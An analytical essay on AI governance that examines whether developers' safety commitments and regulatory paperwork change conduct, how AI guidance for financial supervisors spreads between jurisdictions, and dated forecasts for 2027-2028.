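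The AI Safety Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. In July 2026 its panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest grades both overall (C+) and for safety frameworks (B-). The overall grades partly reflect the institute's priorities. For example, one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

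None of these studies observed developers at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standard external audits. The evidence that developers' promises are often vague and have weakened is therefore much better than the evidence on whether developers keep them.

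### How symbolic rules can gain substance

Defenders of weak rules argue that such rules are a start. A firm that appoints a head of AI risk for appearances has still hired someone who may want to do the job properly. András Tilcsik describes a similar case at a government agency in a post-communist country in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010). The agency adopted a formal budgeting method to satisfy outsiders, while its managers went on allocating money as they saw fit. To make the method look credible, they recruited people with the right training. These recruits believed in the method, and as they gained influence, the agency began using it to allocate money.

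Evidence from a larger group of organisations also suggests that staff matter. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared how the share of women and Black people in management changed after employers introduced different diversity measures. Training managers to avoid bias had little effect. Employers made broader progress when they made particular people or committees responsible for results, and other measures then worked better too. Employers that assigned this responsibility may have differed in other ways, but the researchers could compare each workplace with its own past.

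Edelman had criticised judges for accepting these kinds of structure too readily. Both findings can be true, because an equal opportunity office can help if its staff have real authority, but a judge who sees only that the office exists can't tell whether they do.

Records can also help people the firm did not write them for. New York's state auditors found potential violations at companies that had published their audits, so even poor documents gave them something to check. Outsiders could point to xAI's missing evaluation results because the company had promised them in writing. California can now fine a company for breaking such a promise, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear.

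If a company can be fined for breaking its written promises, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Concern about liability may also keep companies from publishing unfavorable audits in New York. A rule that sets a minimum for what the document must contain reduces the problem, because a company can't then protect itself by writing a vaguer one.

Adopting an expectation doesn't guarantee that conduct will change. The administrative capacity that countries built to join the EU outlasted the pressure to build it, but in Zhu's evidence on safety frameworks, developers usually weakened their existing commitments. Tilcsik's recruits succeeded because they gained power, which an AI risk officer who reports to the head of sales probably won't do.

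### What was in place where conduct changed

An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on how to make paperwork change conduct. Factories had to submit yearly emissions audits but chose and paid their own auditors, who reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund. Technicians repeated some measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy.

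Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts coming from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear penalties. The experiment combined inspection, access to evidence, a measurable outcome and a credible sanction, so it can't show how much each contributed. These four elements recur in other cases where firms or governments changed what they did, though usually not all together.

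Inspection seems to help even when firms made their commitments voluntarily. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites that had told the environmental regulator they would police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through if inspectors often visited them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record. Sanctions therefore work better as a known possibility than as a threat used to obtain commitments.

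Access to evidence matters most when inspectors can compare a firm's figures with someone else's. Behn and colleagues found that German banks underestimated default risk less for the few companies that had outside credit ratings, which gave supervisors a benchmark. Asian governments likewise published economic data, which investors could check, more reliably than they reformed boardroom practices that investors couldn't observe. Outsiders have no comparable benchmark for most AI safety claims.

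The German banks also show the limits of inspection. Supervisors could inspect them and their models, and could eventually observe defaults, yet the banks' estimates remained too low. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far too many for supervisors to check every input, and a bank saved money with every estimate it lowered. Supervisors will struggle to keep estimates accurate through inspection wherever a firm profits directly from the number it reports. Mehta's proposed safety buffers would give AI laboratories the same incentive.

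Some of Gujarat's methods would transfer to AI fairly easily. A city could assign the auditors of hiring tools at random and pay them from a common fund. A supervisor of frontier developers could pick a few safety tests at random each year and have its own staff repeat them. Under Illinois's law, by contrast, developers will hire their own auditors from 2028, as Gujarat's factories once did. Finding an outcome as easy to measure as pollution would be much harder. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, but a supervisor who repeats a developer's test learns only whether the developer reported the result honestly, and the test may be a poor guide to how the model will behave once people use it.

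## Measuring the spread and predicting where it goes next

To distinguish diffusion from independent decisions, researchers using statistical methods first assume that each government acted alone, as Gilardi explains. They then check whether the earlier choices of a government's peers help predict when it adopts a policy.

### A model of adoption

The usual statistical tool is a discrete-time model, which divides history into years. Each authority contributes one observation a year until it adopts the policy, and then drops out of the data. The model estimates the chance, p, that an authority without the policy will adopt it this year:

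log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × local traits + c × peers' earlier adoptions + d × external pressure

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption, where the odds are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. The number a sets the starting level, and b, c and d measure how much each influence matters. For a bank supervisor, local traits might include the size of its staff and the number of its banks that use AI. External pressure might be a condition on a loan.

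Suppose a supervisor has a 5% chance of adopting AI guidance this year, or odds of 1 to 19. If a peer's adoption doubles the odds to 2 to 19, the chance becomes 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. In the formula, doubling the odds means adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the right side. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a small chance but raises a 50% chance only to 67%. Over ten years, a supervisor with a 5% chance each year has a 40% chance of adopting, compared with 63% for one with a 9.5% chance each year.

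Leaving a local trait out of a model can make independent decisions look like diffusion. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 American states with committees on AI and cites research finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. If two neighbouring states both have committees, they may pass similar laws independently, and an analyst whose model omits committees would wrongly attribute the similarity to one state's influence on the other. The committees may not be the cause either, because a legislature that already wants AI laws is more likely to set one up.

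Researchers measure peers' adoptions as a weighted average, with weights based on who they think influences whom. Suppose a supervisor's banks do 60% of their foreign business in the United States, 30% in Britain and 10% in Singapore, and only Britain and Singapore have the guidance in question. A study of competition would weight the three countries by business, which puts the supervisor's exposure to the guidance at 0.4. A study of emulation would count all three authorities equally if they sit on the same committee, which puts it at 0.67. In the research on investment treaties that Gilardi reviews, a country that exported mainly coffee to Europe was more likely to sign if other countries selling coffee there had signed, but not if the signatories mainly sold steel to North America.

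### Antismoking rules in American cities

The best model for a study of how AI guidance spreads is Shipan and Volden's (2008) study of tobacco rules, *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. On average, a city without a given rule had about a 1.5% chance of adopting it in any year.

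They measured each mechanism separately and included all of them in one model, which also controlled for city traits such as population, income, education and form of government, and for state traits such as smoking rates and tobacco production. The percentages below follow from their estimates.

| Mechanism | Measure | Example | Change in odds of adoption | Change in odds, measured two years earlier |
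|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities with the rule | 10 percentage points higher | +38% | +28% |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles without the rule, relative to the city's own | Five times the city's own | −15% | −12% |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the state has the rule | It does | +58% | +28% |
| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law on the subject | It does | −29% | −34% |
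| Coercion | Whether the state bars or limits local rules | It does | −94% | −94% |

Studying one mechanism at a time would have been misleading. In a model without the other mechanisms, a rule in the nearest bigger city tripled the odds that a city would adopt one. Most of that difference disappeared when the model included the learning measure, so much of what had looked like copying a leader was part of a wider response to cities across the state.

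Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, also faded fastest. They expected this because a city that wants to resemble a leading city will copy it quickly or lose interest, while evidence about a policy and pressure from competitors stay relevant for years. When they used each measure's value from two years earlier, the estimate for emulation fell by almost half and became statistically weak, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Part of this contrast may come from the measures. The share of a state's population under a rule changes slowly, so its value two years ago is close to its value today, but a single neighbour's decision changes from no to yes in one year.

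The effects also varied with city size. A rule in the nearest bigger city raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for one of 500,000, but made no difference to a city of about 1.2 million. Fear of losing business to an equally large neighbour disappeared at a population of about 147,000. Larger cities responded more to the learning measure, but state laws held back both large and small cities.

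The learning measure would not transfer well to AI guidance, because it counts how many people live under a rule, not whether the rule works. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that cities rarely repealed antismoking rules and that health researchers had found the rules effective. Neither reason applies to guidance on models, since the American agencies withdrew theirs in 2026 and hardly anyone has measured its results. To identify learning, a study of AI guidance would need a direct measure of success, such as fewer faulty models.

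The NAIC's bulletin shows what the adoption model can add to a simple count. In the first half of 2024, 13 of the 51 possible adopters (the states and the District of Columbia) adopted the bulletin, or 25%. In the second half, eight of the remaining 38 did, or 21%. In all of 2025, only four of the remaining 30 did, or 13%. The rate fell even among the states that could still adopt, which is the pattern Shipan and Volden found for emulation. But the most willing states probably adopted first, and a few large states already had their own rules. Either would produce the same decline even if the effect of emulation did not fade.

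### Comparing texts

Dates show who adopted first, but shared wording is better evidence that one authority used another's work. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared about 500,000 US state legislative bills using an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It looks for the best-matching passage in two texts, adding points for each matching word and subtracting them for each mismatch or gap.

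Suppose the algorithm compares "insurers should maintain an inventory of AI systems" with "insurers must maintain a current inventory of AI systems", adding two points for each matching word and subtracting one for each mismatch or gap. The last four words are identical and score eight. The full sentences have six matches, two mismatches and one gap, so they score nine, and the algorithm picks the longer passage. It can therefore find lightly edited passages that a search for identical sentences would miss. But it subtracts only one point for the change from "should" to "must", which may turn advice into a duty. Connecticut made this change to the NAIC's text, so someone still has to read the passages the algorithm finds.

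Another difficulty is boilerplate, the standard phrases that appear in legal texts on any subject. Linder and colleagues lower a passage's score more the closer its vocabulary is to that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches. A passage with a score of 200 and an average similarity of 0.6 falls to 80, while a more distinctive one with a score of 150 and a similarity of 0.1 falls only to 135. For AI guidance, the boilerplate would include "transparency", "accountability" and much of the vocabulary that authorities share through the OECD.

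Linder and colleagues tested the method against an earlier study that had identified pairs of states in which one often followed the other's policies, and found that these pairs also shared more text. They then checked the scores against lists of similar bills compiled by an association of state legislatures. High scores reliably indicated that two bills belonged on the same list, but most pairs on the same list did not score highly. Text reuse is therefore much better at confirming copying than at ruling it out.

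Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a study in which Pham and others at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University traced copied language through 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions.

### Where the evidence misleads

Supervisory guidance is missing from databases of bills because agencies issue it without a vote in the legislature. A search of legislation would find California's SB 53 and its copy in Illinois, but not SR 11-7, MAS's guidelines or the NAIC's bulletin. For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected similar documents for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all, and had to check each one on official websites. They found that 72% of the documents had no version history, and a researcher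 who finds the same paragraph in two undated texts can't tell which came first.

The school guidance also shows how states that share an adviser can appear to have influenced each other. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, an initiative that the education nonprofit Code.org helped launch. The documents also contain 61 citations of other states' work, but a state took something specific and acknowledged it in only eight cases. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Comparing only the states' texts might therefore suggest that Utah had copied Wyoming. Including the adviser's text in the comparison would fix this. In finance, that would mean adding texts from the NAIC, the FSB, law firms and consultants.

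A common shock can mislead a researcher about timing. Concern in 2026 about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in a cyberattack is an obvious candidate. Most models include a separate term for each year, which removes the effect of a shock that is the same for everyone. But a supervisor of large, highly connected banks would probably worry more about Mythos than a supervisor of small rural lenders would, and a yearly term can't remove that difference.

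A better test compares authorities that face the same shock but have different connections. Suppose 40 supervisors oversee similar banks, and 20 of them sit on a committee with an early adopter. If eight committee members and seven of the others issue guidance the next year, the shock is probably responsible. If the figures are 12 and three, the committee probably mattered, although the numbers don't show whether its members learned from the early adopter or copied it.

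The last problem is having too few cases. Shipan and Volden had about 500 adoptions. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten adoptions for every influence in the model, so the 26 recorded adoptions of the NAIC's bulletin could support a model with two or three influences, and national guidance on AI in finance could support perhaps one. With few cases, even a large difference may look like chance. Among the states with school guidance, those that discussed rural or underserved pupils had a median Democratic share of legislative seats of 62.5%, compared with 38.1% for the rest, yet this 24-point gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly all of the tests by Memon and colleagues found no clear link between a state's traits and the content of its guidance, but they could have detected only very strong links.

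### Public AI registers

Das and Guha (2026) handle these limits well in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. These registers are public lists of the AI systems that government bodies use, much like the inventories that supervisors want from banks. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and reduced the registers' forms to 23 possible fields, such as a system's name, its risks and how to appeal against its decisions.

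Das and Guha measured the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields in both by the number in at least one. Two registers with ten fields each, eight of them shared, would score 8/12, or 0.67. If governments copied their contemporaries, registers that started at about the same time should look more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and other pairs 0.504. When Das and Guha shuffled the starting dates at random, about 18% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be chance. They also found no clear regional groups.

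Das and Guha say that even a significant cluster would only have been consistent with diffusion. It would not have tested for learning, competition, coercion or emulation, because governments with similar administrative problems may design similar forms. To identify a mechanism, they would want evidence of a relationship, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or officials' accounts of their choices. Their result doesn't rule out diffusion either, because it rests on few registers and because a government could take the idea of a register from abroad but design the form itself.

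The contents of the registers are more informative than their dates. Every register lists the system and the organisation responsible for it. Only two have a field for risks, two for external evaluation, and one, the American inventory, for appeals. The American form is the broadest, with 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of it on average. Argentina's form has five fields, all of them filled in.

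### What each mechanism predicts

Nobody has yet run a model like Shipan and Volden's on AI guidance for financial firms. The predictions in the table are inferences from research on other policies and from the first few years of AI guidance.

| Mechanism | Likely first movers | Provisions most likely to travel | Expected effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Large supervisors with specialists and good data | Controls that have measured results or that firms have found workable | Substantial, but slow to arrive |
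| Emulation | Smaller authorities in the same associations as a respected leader | Definitions, principles and whole model texts | Small at first |
| Competition | Financial centres whose business can easily move | Delays, exemptions and longer timetables | Quick, because firms use a relaxation at once |
| Coercion | Authorities that face a definite penalty by a definite date | Whatever the stronger body can check | Substantial where someone inspects, small elsewhere |

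If emulation works for supervisors as it did for cities, a small authority that hasn't copied a leader within two or three years probably won't do so without a new reason. MAS issued its final guidelines in October 2026, so most supervisors that copy Singapore because of its reputation should do so by the end of 2029. Those that adopt later are more likely to be responding to evidence or pressure.

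Competition should affect small financial centres most, as it affected small cities. A small centre that relies on trading firms has more to lose from strict guidance than Singapore or London do, so it is more likely to adopt the American exclusion of generative AI.

Coercion may work best at preventing new rules. State bans on local antismoking rules cut a city's odds of adopting one by 94%, a far larger effect than any other in the study. If Congress overrode state AI laws, states would probably pass almost no new ones on the same subjects. But they could rush to pass laws first if the federal law spared existing ones and took effect a few months after its passage. Shipan and Volden cite research on a similar rush in North Carolina, which gave its cities and counties three months to pass smoking rules before a ban on new ones took effect. They passed 89 in those months, compared with 16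 in all the years before.

### Cheap and costly provisions

Across all four mechanisms, provisions that are cheap to meet and easy to check should spread further than expensive ones. A bank with 40 AI tools might spend $80,000 on an inventory, at $2,000 per tool, but $8 million on independent validation, at $200,000 per tool. An examiner can also see within minutes whether the inventory exists, but needs time and expertise to judge a validation. A board's duty to oversee AI is similarly easy to check, because a bank can show it has met the duty by producing meeting minutes.

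The early evidence mostly fits. Public registers nearly always contain names but seldom contain evaluations. In the school guidance, 92% of documents mention training for teachers without saying who should provide it or what it should cover. MAS gave firms an extra year for the expensive controls. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists testing, monitoring, data management and change management among them.

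The main exception is the United States, where the agencies replacing SR 11-7 dropped the board's responsibility, an inexpensive requirement, but kept independent challenge and outcomes analysis, which are expensive. This may be because bankers helped shape a revision that removed formalities, whereas most new adopters are writing their first text.

A forecast can test the general claim. Of the next ten national financial supervisors to issue their first AI guidance after December 2026, at least eight will probably ask firms for both an AI inventory and oversight by the board or senior management. At most four will probably ask firms both to validate generative AI independently and to compare its results with actual outcomes. If six or more ask for both of these costly controls, the general claim is wrong.

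### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Six dated forecasts follow from these inferences. The percentages are judgements, not the output of a model.

| Date | Forecast | Chance | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | By 30 June 2027, most large developers covered by New York's RAISE Act use the same safety framework for New York and California | 90% | Half or more publish separate frameworks with different commitments |
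| May 2027 | OSFI's guideline E-23 takes effect in Canada with generative AI still in scope | 90% | OSFI postpones it or exempts generative AI |
| October 2027 | MAS's expectations on oversight and risk systems start on time and cover AI agents | 90% | MAS delays them or leaves agents out |
| December 2027 | The EU's high-risk duties start on time for credit scoring | 70% | The EU postpones them again |
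| October 2028 | MAS's first published review after this date finds more firms behind on testing and monitoring than on inventories and accountability | 80% | Firms are equally far behind on both, or further behind on inventories and accountability |
| During 2028 | No auditor publicly reports that a developer failed to comply substantially with Illinois's law | 85% | One or more auditors do |

The New York forecast is based on the extra work of maintaining two versions of a framework. The two states' laws share a template, so a developer gains little from writing a second version. If developers still made stronger promises in New York, its rules would have more independent influence than their wording suggests. Counting published frameworks would be of very little use, since most of these developers already have one.

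Canada is the best place to test whether competition with the United States shapes supervisory expectations. If OSFI grants an exemption, its stated reasons would help to distinguish competition from learning. If it keeps the guideline unchanged, that would be only weak evidence against competition, because supervisors seldom revise a text before it takes effect.

MAS's planned 2027 consultation on AI agents will be a further test of whether MAS is learning, because a supervisor that was learning would ask for examples of failure as well as good practice. The forecast for October 2028 can be scored only if MAS publishes a review by the end of 2029, as it did after examining banks' use of AI in 2024.

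The EU's date is the least certain of the six. Legislators have already moved it once, and the reasons they gave, missing standards and worries about competitiveness, could recur. But the date is now fixed in law, so another delay would need a new amendment. A second delay would suggest that competition is still weakening the costly parts of the Act.

Even if the duties start on time, they will probably change little about credit scoring outside Europe, because lenders tend to serve regional markets. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were particularly likely to spread beyond the EU. By the end of 2028, companies that sell hiring software in both the EU and the United States should therefore be more likely to give American customers their EU documentation than European banks are to apply the EU's credit-scoring duties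 to their American models. A survey that found the reverse would cast serious doubt on the argument that companies extend EU rules abroad to avoid the cost of separate versions.

Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, so a run of favourable reports in 2028 would be weak evidence that the developers had kept their promises. An unfavourable report would be much more informative, because the auditor would have risked losing a client by publishing it. If Congress overrides the Illinois law before the audits begin, the forecast no longer applies.

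The audits also offer a test of why other states copy. There is perhaps a 60% chance that at least one more state will enact an audit requirement before any results from Illinois become public. Copying that early would point to emulation or a wish for common rules. If legislatures instead wait for the first reports and copy the requirement only if the audits uncover real problems, they will be learning from Illinois's results.
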